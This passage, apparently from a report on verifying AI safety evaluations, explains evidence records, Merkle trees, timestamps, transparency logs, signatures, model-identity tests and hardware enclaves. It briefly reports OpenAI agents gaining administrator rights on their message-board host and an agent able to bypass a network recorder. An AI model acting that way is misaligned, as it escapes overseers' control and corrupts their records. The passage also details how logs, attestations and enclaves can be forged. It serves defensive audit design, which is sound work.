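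| Laboratory trial with people | Plan, random allocation and pass marks | Chats, searches, notebooks, and the label and handovers of each sample | Instrument readings, and who knew the allocation |
| Cyber range | Copies of every machine's disk | Commands, outputs, system logs and network traffic | Evidence of how the agent completed each step |

The record has to show which test questions the evaluators used to tune their prompts. Evaluators often adjust prompts to get a model's best performance, and the score may be too high if they tune on the same questions they report. As a starting point, the International Network suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final result.

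Each question also needs a permanent identifier. Until a fix in August, Inspect could number the questions in some shuffled sets differently each time. UK AISI acknowledges that this silently corrupted retries, which use the numbers to match finished answers with their questions.

A laboratory trial produces much of its evidence away from the computer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) followed 153 people with little laboratory experience for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants attempted five tasks that together model the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave 77 participants language models as well as the internet, and 76 the internet alone. On the main measure, four people with language models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks,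 a difference well within chance.

With counts this small, a single labelling error could have reversed the direction of the result. If somebody had credited one success in the internet group to a participant with language models, the language-model group would have had 5 successes out of 77 (6.5%) and the internet group 4 out of 76 (5.3%), a difference still within chance.

Hong and colleagues took several precautions against errors and bias. An independent statistician drew the groups with a program that used public random numbers from NIST, at times the team had registered in advance. Others can therefore check the draw, and the statistician could not secretly repeat it to get a convenient split. The allocation went straight into a database that hid it from study staff. Participants submitted samples under secret codes to two couriers, who knew the groups but had no part in the study's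 design, scoring or analysis. The assessors received samples from both groups in mixed batches.

The dates of decisions matter too. The team changed the pass mark for one of the core tasks after the study had ended but before the analysts learned the group assignments. Dated records confirming that order make the change easier to accept, because the same change made afterwards could look like an attempt to choose the result.

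A trial needs the chat logs as well as the final count. New models from OpenAI and Anthropic became available to participants in August, so "had access to language models" does not identify which models a person used on a given day. About 60% of the participants with language models uploaded images, so a text-only log would omit part of what they asked. Inspect can leave images out of its logs to save space, and nobody can restore them from the log later. The chats also helped explain the weak result, because they showed that the models often gave wrong information for one of the core tasks.

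But chats contain only the advice. To find out whether a participant followed it, an auditor would need laboratory notebooks with a dated entry for each attempt, including the failed ones. Records of partial progress can also change how the results are interpreted. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 intermediate steps, and the group with language models did better on 21 of them but no better on the main measure.

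On a cyber range, a practice network of several machines, the agent changes the evidence as it works. One range at the UK AI Security Institute simulates a 32-step attack. A transcript of such an attempt contains the agent's commands and the text that came back, but it may omit programs that kept running in the background and effects on other machines. The evaluator therefore needs an image of each machine, a copy of its whole disk, from the start and end of the test. Inspect's log includes the test environment's configuration file, but that file may only give the name of an image that someone has since replaced.

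The volume of material is another difficulty. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 much smaller cyber tasks, and many of the transcripts ran to more than 10,000 words. Reviewers need software to search that much text. NIST and UK AISI have written joint guidance on building such tools, which starts with preparing the log data. If evaluators compare the model with human experts, they need equivalent records of the humans' work. Inspect can save everything a person types into the test machine and everything that comes back, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.agent*.

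Network captures, which are copies of the traffic between machines, provide a check on the transcript. If an agent's transcript shows that it copied a file from another computer but the capture contains no such transfer, the output may be fake. But the capture has to cover every route out of the test environment. One of Inspect's example set-ups sent traffic through a recording program, but until a fix in August, an agent could bypass the program by ignoring the settings that directed traffic to it. It is safer to block every route that doesn't pass through the recorder.

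## How can later changes to the record be detected and its authors identified?

If an employee secretly changed seven marks in Heron's log, a digest stored elsewhere would reveal the change. But a single digest for the whole log doesn't show which transcript changed, and checking one transcript requires the entire file. Engineers solve both problems by computing a digest for each transcript and linking the digests together.

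### From single digests to a Merkle tree

Suppose Heron's evaluator runs a test of eight probes and computes a digest of each transcript, D1 to D8. If someone edits transcript five, it will no longer match D5, while the other seven will still match theirs. Each digest should cover the whole record of the probe, including its number, time and settings. Otherwise someone could move a genuine answer to a different question and every digest would still match.

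Separate digests don't protect the set, because somebody could delete transcript five and D5 together. A hash chain exposes such a deletion. The harness computes the first link from D1, the second from the first link and D2, and so on:

link *n* = hash(link *n* − 1, D*n*)

The eighth link therefore depends on all eight transcripts and their order. The evaluator has to keep only that link's value safe, because later dropping, changing or swapping a transcript will produce a different value.

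A chain suits a test in progress because the harness can add a link as each probe finishes, but checking a single transcript is laborious. To show that transcript five belongs to the chain, the evaluator must supply the fourth link and the digests D6, D7 and D8. In a chain of 1,024 transcripts, proving that the first one belongs requires the other 1,023 digests.

A Merkle tree needs far fewer. The harness hashes the eight digests in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one digest, the root, remains:

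```
                    root
                 /        \
            D1–4            D5–8
           /    \          /    \
       D1–2     D3–4    D5–6     D7–8
       /  \     /  \    /  \     /  \
      D1  D2   D3  D4  D5  D6   D7  D8
```

To show that transcript five belongs to the set, the evaluator hands over the transcript and three digests: D6, D7–8 and D1–4. A reader who already has the root then works upwards:

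1. Compute D5 from the transcript.
2. Hash D5 with D6 to get D5–6.
3. Hash D5–6 with D7–8 to get D5–8.
4. Hash D1–4 with D5–8 and compare the result with the root.

The reader never sees the other seven transcripts. If someone has changed "cannot" to "can" in transcript five, then D5 changes, and so do D5–6, D5–8 and the final result, which no longer matches the root. The other 11 digests in the tree stay the same, so anyone with the full set of original digests can trace the change to transcript five. If the hash function is sound, a forger has no practical way to find false values for the three digests that would produce the original root.

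Doubling the number of transcripts adds one digest to the proof. A SHA-256 digest is 32 bytes, so the proof for one of 1,024 transcripts needs ten digests, or 320 bytes. The proof for one of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic searched after the July incident would need at most 18 digests, or 576 bytes.

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) defines such a tree exactly, even when the number of entries isn't a power of two. A reader has to know the number of entries because it determines the shape of the tree. The definition also adds a fixed byte to the front of each entry before hashing, and a different byte to the front of each pair of digests. Without these bytes, a forger could present a pair of digests from inside the tree as an entry.

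### Why somebody else has to hold the root

None of this stops an evaluator who keeps the only copy of the root. After changing the seven marks, the evaluator can recompute every digest from the bottom up, and the new tree will be just as consistent as the old one. An evaluator who keeps a hash chain can likewise rebuild it from the first link. The root becomes useful evidence once someone the evaluator doesn't control has a copy.

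Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, took as their model the laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make tampering hard to hide and which a notary can stamp regularly. A digital service could do the notary's job by signing the digest of a customer's document together with the date, but a dishonest service could sign any date it liked. Haber and Stornetta therefore proposed that each certificate also contain the previous customer's digest and a hash of the earlier links. The service tells each customer who came next, so anyone who doubts a date can ask the next customer for their certificate and check that it contains the disputed digest. To backdate a document, the service would have to insert its digest into certificates that other people already hold. The remaining attack is to invent a series of customers longer than even the most suspicious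 challenger would check.

Publishing a digest in a newspaper makes even that attack difficult, because a forger would have to replace the newspaper in every library that keeps it. The company Surety has used these ideas since 1995, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020), which shows photographs of Haber in 2018 with the company's then-current digest circled in the New York Times. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) added trees to the scheme so that one published digest could cover many documents.

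Evaluators also have to consider that an intruder could take over the logging machine during a test, because in July some of OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights on the system that stored their message board. Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* describes a way to protect the entries written before a takeover. The logging machine shares a secret key with a trusted machine elsewhere. It uses the key to compute a check value for each entry, then replaces the key with its hash and destroys the old one. Because nobody can run a hash function backwards, an intruder who arrives after entry 500 cannot work out the earlier keys, and so cannot forge entries 1 to 500. The intruder can still delete them, but the trusted machine will detect the gap when the two machines next communicate.

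The method doesn't protect entries written after the takeover. It also depends on the logging machine destroying its old keys, so it wouldn't stop an evaluator who planned to cheat from the start and copied the first key. Schneier and Kelsey add that a machine with a fast, reliable and permanent connection doesn't need their method, since it can send every entry to the trusted machine immediately. An AI test harness often has such a connection because it has to reach the model.

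The evaluator has to judge how often to send out a root. If it sends only the final root of an eight-hour run, someone has up to eight hours to alter the first transcripts. Schneier and Kelsey also suggest that two machines that don't fully trust each other should record each other's latest link in their own logs. A developer and an outside evaluator could do this every few minutes during a test, so that neither could alter its earlier entries without the other's help.

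### Timestamps from an outside authority

The simplest form of outside anchoring is a trusted timestamp. The evaluator sends the root to a time-stamping authority, which returns a signed token containing the root, the time, a serial number and, optionally, the accuracy of the clock. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), which engineers usually call RFC 3161, defines the format.

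The authority receives only a digest, so the evaluator can stamp hazardous transcripts without showing them to anyone. (If a transcript is short or predictable, the evaluator should mix in a secret random value before hashing, or an outsider could confirm a guess at the text.)

A timestamp shows that a file existed by a certain time, but the file could be much older. To help show that it was created after a certain time, Stornetta and his co-authors recommend including a reference to an event that nobody could have predicted. For example, an evaluator could put a fresh public random number from NIST in every prompt of a run. Nobody could have produced that exact transcript before NIST published the number, but someone could paste the number into an old transcript. The developer's own list of requests would therefore be better evidence of when the model answered.

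RFC 3161 tokens also don't identify the person who requested them. An evaluator could alter a copy of the log on the evening of the test, get genuine stamps for both versions, and decide a year later which to show. To prevent this, the evaluator has to commit to one version in a place where others would notice a second one.

### Public logs and their witnesses

A transparency log is such a place. The best-known example, Certificate Transparency, covers the certificates that browsers use to check that they have reached, say, a bank's real website. If a certification authority issues the bank's certificate to the wrong person, that person can impersonate the bank. Authorities therefore enter their certificates in public logs, where the bank can look for any it didn't request. RFC 6962 describes the first version. RFC 9162, by Laurie and colleagues, formally replaces it but has only experimental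 status.

Laurie and colleagues point out that the same mechanism could log any kind of data. An evaluator could register the root of each run under its own name, with a run number. If it registered two versions of run 3, anyone could find both.

The log is itself a growing Merkle tree, and its operator regularly publishes a signed root. A consistency proof shows that the operator has added entries without changing or removing any. Suppose the diagram above shows a log whose operator published its root at four entries and again at eight. An outsider who saved the first root, D1–4, needs one more digest, D5–8. Hashing the two together should give the new root. If the operator had changed entry two in the meantime, the new root would depend on a different D1–4, and the check would fail. For a log of a million entries, a consistency proof needs at most 21 digests.

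A dishonest operator could still show one tree to the evaluator and another to the public. RFC 9162 does not prevent this, so its users have to trust the operator. One remedy is to have independent organisations, called witnesses, check a consistency proof for each new root and then add their own signatures. *tlog cosignature* specifies a format that places these signatures below the log's name, size and root.

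A witness can confirm only what the log's operator showed it. According to a message on the mailing list of Sigsum, a project that develops public logs for signatures, a witness has no earlier root to compare with the first one it receives. In the worst case, described in another Sigsum message, the reader of a proof and the person monitoring the log rely on entirely different witnesses. The operator could then show each group of witnesses a different tree without anyone noticing.

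The usual safeguard is to fix a list of witnesses and require signatures from a certain number of them, as transparency.dev's *Can I get a witness network* explains. With five witnesses and a requirement of three signatures, a single dishonest witness can be enough for the operator to get two different trees signed. The operator shows one tree to two of the honest witnesses and the second tree to the other two, and the dishonest witness signs both. If readers require four signatures, any two groups of four share at least three witnesses, so the operator would need three dishonest witnesses.

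In 1991, Haber and Stornetta proposed a related scheme in which a document's digest selects the people who must sign it, so that the author can't choose friends. If half of all possible signers were corrupt and the digest selected 40, a forger would need about a trillion attempts, on average, to find a digest that selected only corrupt signers.

Witnesses could confirm that everyone sees the same root for Heron's run 3, but they don't read the entries, so somebody else has to examine the run. The service is also new. An undated page on transparency.dev lists test witnesses run by Google's TrustFabric team and describes the team's production witness as still in preparation.

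Operators can also shut down their logs. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues website certificates, has retired the logs it ran under RFC 6962, according to its *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs*. An evaluator should therefore register important roots in more than one log and store the proofs and signed roots with the transcripts.

### What each party should sign

It is better for each party to sign the facts it knows firsthand than for one party to sign the finished report. With a single signature, readers can't tell which facts the signer was in a position to know. An outside evaluator, for instance, normally can't see which version of Heron the developer's servers ran.

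| Signer | Facts to vouch for | Records to include by digest |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Model version, safeguards in force, and the account and period of the test | List of request IDs, with digests of requests and responses |
| Evaluator | Test questions, settings, harness version and the runs carried out | Test plan, signed before the first probe, and the root of each run's log |
| Grader | The mark for each transcript and the instructions used | Transcripts, scoring guide and file of marks |
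| Report's author | How the published figures follow from the marks | Final report, grader's statement and the code for the calculation |

A model used as a grader can't take responsibility for its marks, so the organisation that runs it should sign them and state the model's version. A human grader who wants to stay anonymous could sign with a staff number, provided the evaluator keeps a list matching numbers to names.

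Each signer should include the digest of the previous statement. The report's author cites the grader's statement, and the grader cites the root of the evaluator's log. A reader can then trace the published score of 41 back to the transcripts. If somebody has since changed a mark, the file of marks won't match the digest in the grader's statement.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a similar bundle for funding agencies that use a language model to assess applications. The bundle links the application, the model, the scoring guide and the output, with a signature from secure hardware. It includes digests of both the original application and the cleaned-up text that the model received, so an auditor can check what the agency removed. Evaluators who reformat their questions before sending them could likewise record digests of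 both versions. Bicakci claims that the bundle makes part of the process checkable, not that it makes the assessment fair or correct.

### The layout of a signed statement

An evaluator doesn't have to invent a file format. In-toto is an open format for statements about how somebody built or tested a piece of software, and DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope) is a wrapper that holds a statement and its signatures. For Heron's run 3, the evaluator could fill in the fields like this:

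| Layer | Field | Content |
|---|---|---|
| DSSE envelope | `payloadType` | A label identifying the content as an in-toto statement |
| DSSE envelope | `payload` | The whole in-toto statement, encoded as text |
| DSSE envelope | `signatures` | The evaluator's signature and, optionally, an identifier for the key |
| In-toto statement | `_type` | The version of the in-toto format |
| In-toto statement | `subject` | The name of the log for run 3 and its SHA-256 digest |
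| In-toto statement | `predicateType` | An identifier for the kind of claim, such as a test result |
| In-toto statement | `predicate` | The claim: test plan digest, settings, harness version, start and end times, number of transcripts and root |

The signature covers the label and the exact bytes of the statement, so the check fails if someone relabels the statement as a different kind of document or changes even its spacing. The archive therefore has to preserve the original file, not a reformatted copy.

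Akka's *Signed evidence* describes a commercial product that uses this combination. The product attacks a customer's AI system to find weaknesses and writes one signed bundle per run, containing the outcome of every attempt, the version of the test data, the name and build of the target model, the version of each scoring rule, and a digest of the final report. When the customer tests its own system, the bundle proves only that someone with the customer's key signed a file describing a run. In that case, Akka goes too far in telling customers that a compliance review can treat the bundle as proof that the run took place.

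### Sigstore, model signing and SCITT

Readers also need to know which key belongs to whom. Sigstore, a free open-source signing service, ties signatures to existing accounts. The signer logs in, for instance with a work email address, and receives a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that links a new key to that address. The signer uses the key once and discards it, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log. No one can steal the key after it is discarded, but someone who takes over the email account can still sign in its owner's name.

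The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025. The tool computes a digest of every file in a model and signs the list of digests, either through Sigstore or with the developer's own key. Heron's developer could use it to commit to the exact files it offered for testing. An outside evaluator who only sends queries to the developer's servers would need other evidence that those files produced the answers.

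The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a project called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) that extends the idea behind Certificate Transparency to signed statements of any kind. The design, which Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues describe in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, requires the signer to name the statement's issuer and subject. A transparency service checks the signature against its published rules, adds the statement to a log and returns a receipt containing a signed proof that the log includes the statement. Readers can check the receipt offline. The paper's example receipt comes from a log with eight entries and contains three digests, as in the Heron example.

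Two features of the architecture would suit dangerous-capability evaluations. An issuer can sign and register the digest of a file that is too large or too sensitive to send. Statements by different parties can also share a subject, so a reader who looks up Heron's run 3 could find the evaluator's result, the developer's objection and any later correction. The architecture accepts in-toto and other formats as content.

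The IETF published the architecture in June 2026 as RFC 9943, a proposed standard. IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, a status page with entries up to 21 November, shows that the companion document on how software should communicate with a transparency service is with the editors. On 17 December, the IETF's steering group is due to consider a document on one type of receipt. The page also lists 39 related drafts, about half of which mention AI or agents in their titles. The drafts include proposals for recording a model's refusals and for registering evaluation criteria before a run. These are individual submissions, which anyone can make, and the IETF has not endorsed them. An evaluator could adopt the general architecture today but would have to choose its own fields for test results.

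### Stolen keys and backdating

A signature alone doesn't show when someone made it, because whoever holds the key can write any date in the statement. Suppose a thief copies the key of Heron's evaluator on 3 May. The evaluator finds out on 20 May and revokes the key by announcing that nobody should trust it any longer. Without outside timestamps, readers would have to doubt everything ever signed with that key, even statements dated April, because the thief could have backdated them.

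If the evaluator signed Heron's log and had the signature timestamped on 28 April, the log remains credible. *Requirements for Time-Stamping Authorities* (Pinkas, 2003) describes a main use of timestamps as showing that someone made a signature while their certificate was still valid. A statement dated 28 April whose earliest timestamp is from 12 May is suspect.

Timestamps can't separate genuine from forged signatures made between 3 and 20 May. The evaluator would have to check each one against its own files and sign the genuine records again with a new key. It could shorten such a period by watching the public log for statements it didn't issue, as a bank watches for certificates issued in its name. A dishonest signer might also try to disown an awkward result by claiming that someone had stolen the key, but that claim fails if the result's timestamp is earlier than the supposed theft.

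A thief could also steal the time-stamping authority's key and then issue stamps for any past date. Haber and Stornetta's chain of linked records offers some protection, because its dating doesn't depend on signatures. A digest printed in a newspaper in April still shows that the file existed then, whoever holds the keys now.

Birkholz and colleagues require issuers to guard their keys, replace them regularly and avoid using one key for several purposes. Akka's software fits poorly with the last rule because it signs test evidence with the key the customer also uses for software releases. Someone who steals that key from the release system could also forge test results. An evaluator should also keep the signing key away from staff who can edit logs. If the employee who changed Heron's seven marks could also sign the file, the signature would do little to reveal the change.

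The SCITT architecture leaves revocation methods to its users. An evaluator therefore has to decide in advance who can declare a key stolen, where to announce the theft, and how readers should treat older signatures. Software may also reject a signature on an intact file because the key has since expired, so the archive should keep the certificates and timestamps that show the signature was valid when made.

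### False entries and missing ones

Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that issuers can make untrue statements, by mistake or on purpose, and that registration proves only who made them. For example, an evaluator who signed and stamped a log while Inspect was still marking correct answers wrong if they were in bold would have preserved the error. The remedy is to register a correction under the same subject and leave the original in place, so that readers can see both.

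Missing entries are harder to detect. Issuers can register only some of their statements, or none. Birkholz and colleagues advise readers to reject any statement that lacks a receipt from a service they trust. That rule stops an evaluator from presenting an unregistered run later, but it doesn't help readers discover a run that the evaluator never mentions. If Heron's evaluator registered only the lowest-scoring of its five runs, every digest, signature and receipt for that run would pass verification.

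## How can an outsider know which model was tested and that the test ran as described?

Heron's evaluator can sign, timestamp and register a run without knowing which model answered. The developer's servers label their replies "Heron", but the evaluator never sees the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine its answers.

The model tested could differ from the one named in the report. The developer might run a quantised copy, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory. It might also add hidden instructions, allow less reasoning, or leave on a safeguard that blocks biology questions. The model later released to the public can differ from the tested one in the same ways, and some of the differences are deliberate. For example, OpenAI switched off some safeguards for its July cyber tests. Outsiders therefore can't expect the models to be identical,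 and need to know how they differ.

Some companies that resell access to models appear to swap them. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to pass requests on to models such as GPT-5. They found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 research papers. They tested 24 model offerings at three of the services, and 11 failed an identity check. On a set of medical questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. Measured harmfulness was sometimes lower than through the official service and sometimes nearly double, so a safety researcher who used a shadow API may have described the wrong model.

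Those cases concern resellers, but a developer under evaluation can also serve a faulty model by accident. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's service that stopped models from choosing their most likely next token and went undetected for weeks. An evaluator who ran a test in those weeks could have measured a faulty model even though it was correctly named.

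### Signed digests of the weights

The easiest remedy is for the developer to sign a digest of the model's weight files before the test, for instance with the OpenSSF tool, and another at release. Each digest takes one pass through the files and reveals nothing useful about the weights. If the two match, the developer has claimed that the public is getting the weights the evaluator tested.

The evaluator still has to trust the developer to load those files on its servers, but a regulator or investigator who later obtains the files could disprove the claim by computing the digest themselves.

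A digest can't show how much two models differ, because a lightly compressed copy of Heron and an unrelated model would both fail to match Heron's digest. The digest covers only the files used to compute it, so the developer should also sign the hidden instructions, settings and safeguards.

### Statistical comparison of two services

An outsider without the weights can still compare answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, ask whether two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same model. Suppose Heron's evaluator saves ten answers to each of 25 harmless prompts on the day of the test, and collects ten more per prompt after the release. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, software counts the positions at which both have the same token. It then calculates a distance:

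distance = (average agreement among old answers) + (average agreement among new answers) − 2 × (average agreement between old and new)

If the same model wrote both sets, an old and a new answer should match at about as many positions as two old answers or two new ones. The distance is the average number of matches between two old answers, plus the average between two new answers, minus twice the average between an old and a new answer. If all three averages are 12, the distance is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If old and new answers match at only nine positions on average, it is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To check whether a distance of 6 could be due to chance, the software can shuffle the labels "old" and "new" many times and recalculate the distance each time. The evaluator concludes that the models differ if fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance of 6 or more.

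With 250 answers from each side of the comparison, the test detected versions of five open models that had been compressed or watermarked (made to leave a hidden statistical pattern in their text) with a median success rate of 77.4%. It usually detected a model that had received a little extra training. Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial offerings of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

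Anyone can produce reference answers for Llama from its published weights, but with a closed model such as Heron, an outsider can only compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones. That would help show whether the released model matches the tested one, but not whether the tested model was Heron.

The method also assumes that the provider treats the auditor's prompts like everyone else's. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested it against a provider that secretly swaps in a compressed copy for the genuine model. When the copy supplied 20% of the answers, the test raised an alarm no more often than it would by chance. For some smaller models, it detected compression less than 20% of the time even when every answer came from the copy, a much weaker result than Gao and colleagues reported. Asking the model for its name works even less well,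 because a provider can instruct any model to call itself Llama.

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the developer could send only the hazardous questions to a weaker model. A comparison that used encyclopedia prompts, as both studies did, could miss this. The evaluator would have to include prompts in the comparison that the developer couldn't tell apart from the real test questions.

These tests can also raise false alarms. Cai and colleagues note that honest providers can give measurably different answers because they run different software, and a safeguard that the developer openly added at release could also trigger an alarm. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) addresses partial substitution with a benchmark of 16 models in which the auditor estimates the share of requests that went to a substitute. But any such test covers only the period in which the auditor collected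 answers, as Zhang and colleagues point out, and the provider could change the model the next day.

### Replaying the logged answers

An auditor who has the weights can go further and repeat the calculation by loading the files that match the signed digest, entering the logged prompts and checking whether the same answers come out. In practice, the answers often differ even when everyone is honest.

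The same model can give different answers to the same input, mainly because of rounding. A computer that keeps only three significant digits calculates (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because it rounds 100.4 down each time, but it calculates 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. A language model does billions of such additions, and their order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. The differences are usually too small to matter, but occasionally they change which token the model ranks highest, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different word. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model, given the same input 1,000 times with no deliberate randomness, produced 80 different outputs. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several commercial services and to their own copies of two small models, and the outputs never matched exactly.

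Engineers can remove this variation by fixing the order of the additions, if the auditor uses the same software and type of chip as the developer. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that generates tokens the usual fast way, recomputes them in batches of a fixed shape, and releases them only after this check.

Karvonen and colleagues propose a method that tolerates the variation. The auditor doesn't generate a new answer, but feeds the logged one into the model and checks each token in turn. Most services choose a token by adding a random number to the model's score for each candidate and taking the highest total:

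total = model's score + temperature × random number

The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that always produces the same sequence. An auditor who knows the seed can recalculate the totals and see how far the logged token's total falls below the highest. Suppose the logged token is "heat", with a total of 9.30, and the highest total is 9.32, for "cold". A gap of 0.02 looks like rounding. If the total for "heat" were 4.10, the gap of 5.22 would give the auditor reason to suspect a different model, setting or prompt. The auditor averages the gaps over many tokens before drawing a conclusion.

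In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest parties. The method almost perfectly distinguished a model compressed to 4 bits per weight from the original within 300 tokens, while subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. It had trouble with the smallest changes, such as a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, when the auditor had to allow for different types of chip. The largest model tested, with 30 billion parameters, was also the hardest to check.

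Replay requires no extra computation from the developer during the test. The auditor can check an answer faster than generating it, because the model can process all the tokens in parallel. The evaluator should choose the seed before each question, since a developer who could choose it afterwards might try seeds until one gave a convenient answer.

A related method compares fingerprints of the model's internal calculations and can detect 4-bit compression from two tokens. But the fingerprints show only that the model processed the text, not that the model wrote it. A developer could write a harmless answer by hand, run it through the real Heron and submit valid fingerprints.

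The main obstacle to replay is that it requires access to the weights, so the public has to trust whoever does it, such as a government institute or an auditor working on the developer's premises. The developer also has to keep the exact model and its software in working order. Replay takes the logged inputs as given, so it can't show that a tool returned the output recorded in the transcript.

### Trusted execution environments

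A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a hardware-isolated part of a processor that can run code out of reach of the machine's owner. The hardware encrypts the enclave's memory and computes a digest of the software loaded at the start. The chip then signs this digest with a key that the manufacturer has certified, producing a signed statement called an attestation.

Bicakci sets out three checks that an evaluator would make before sending anything secret. The signature must trace back to the chip's manufacturer. The digest must match software that the evaluator has approved. The attestation must also contain a random number that the evaluator has just supplied, so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as new. The evaluator then doesn't have to trust the developer or the cloud host to run the right software, but does have to trust the chip's manufacturer and physical security.

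### Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies this to safety tests. In its scenario, the developer won't share its weights, the auditor shares its questions only with a regulator, and the test runs on a third party's computers. The paper assumes that some attackers can intercept, alter or fake network traffic. Others have physical access to the host machine or full control of it, and might copy its memory or restore an earlier state. The paper excludes attacks that only stop the service from working.

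The design has three protocols:

1. *Prepare* makes a smaller copy of the model when the original doesn't fit in the enclave. The enclave starts from publicly known software, creates an encryption key and publishes an attestation that includes it. The developer checks the attestation and sends the encrypted model. The enclave compresses the model, signs the digests of both versions and returns the compressed copy in encrypted form. Outsiders can then confirm that one model came from the other.
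2. *AttestableAudit* runs the test. The developer sends its encrypted model to a fresh enclave, and the auditor sends its encrypted questions and test code. The code runs in a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can't tamper with the rest of the enclave, and produces one overall result. The enclave publishes the result and an attestation in a transparency log.
3. *Inference* serves the model to users. A new enclave fetches the earlier attestations, loads the developer's model and shuts down if the digest doesn't match. With each answer, the user gets an attestation that links the model, its test result, the prompt and the answer.

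The third protocol addresses the gap between the tested model and the released one, for which the other remedies rely largely on the developer's word or on statistics. It does so imperfectly when the enclave has tested only a compressed copy, which may be less capable than the full model, so its score could understate the danger. Schnabl and colleagues nonetheless treat that test as a valid approximation of the full model's behaviour.

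According to the paper's text, the attestation in the second protocol also ties the result to the model and the test, but in the pseudocode the enclave signs only the digests of the model and the test and publishes the result separately. If programmers followed the pseudocode literally, the host could replace the result after it leaves the enclave. They should include the result in the signed data, preferably with the Merkle root of the transcripts, so that an auditor can trace the overall score back to individual answers.

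The researchers built a prototype on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology, using Llama-3.1-8B compressed to 4 bits per weight. They ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, covering multiple-choice questions, news summaries and toxic chat messages. They compared the enclave with ordinary processors (CPUs) and a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that normally runs such models.

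| Set-up | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 CPU cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Plain CPU, 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| Plain CPU, 8 cores | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% |
| GPU, model not compressed to 4 bits | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The paper reports that the prototype costs 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but this figure matches the ratio of the plain four-core CPU to the GPU. By the same table, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. A short test is still affordable. If Heron gave 100 answers of 300 tokens each, the enclave would take about four and a half hours and cost $1.74. But generating a million tokens for an agent would take more than six days.

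### Enclaves on GPUs

Most of that penalty comes from using CPUs, and recent GPUs also support enclaves. Cai and colleagues found that using an enclave on a single Nvidia H100 running an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reduced throughput by 15.38% with one request at a time and by 2.88% with 64. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports an overhead of under 7% for a model of that size and close to zero for one with 70 billion parameters.

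Larger models need several GPUs at once, and an enclave can now cover several GPUs in a single machine. As recently as April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) named the lack of multi-GPU support as the central limitation of this technology. But in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran a 229-billion-parameter model on four and eight Nvidia B200 chips inside an enclave. Throughput fell by 1–3% with well-configured software, but could fall by 30–40% with standard software. Both authors work for the company Confidential.ai. They measured speed but didn't test whether the protection holds, and they didn't measure models spread over several machines.

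The cost of running the model is therefore no longer a good reason to avoid enclaves, at least for models that fit on one machine. But outside evaluators still can't get enclaves through the main developers' APIs. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offers Nvidia's enclave technology through its API. Google sells enclaves for other cloud work but not for Gemini requests, and OpenAI and Anthropic document no such service. Bicakci mentions that Anthropic has published a technical approach, but evaluators can't use a published design to verify a test.

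### Physical attacks on enclaves

In autumn 2025, researchers showed that people with physical access to a server can defeat enclaves cheaply. KU Leuven announced Battering RAM, an attack that uses hardware costing less than €50 to extract data from servers protected by Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV. Another attack, WireTap, worked against SGX. According to Intel, both attacks can expose the keys that sign its attestations. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the equipment for the two attacks at $50 to $1,000.

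The third attack is the most relevant to AI tests. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) spent under $1,000 on equipment, compared with about $170,000 cited in earlier work. They extracted a signing key from an Intel machine that passed as fully up to date and could then sign false attestations. They also obtained keys from inside an enclave on recent AMD chips, and ran GPU work without protection while still passing Nvidia's attestation check. A developer with the same skills could claim that a test ran on Heron inside an enclave when it ran on a different model on an ordinary server.

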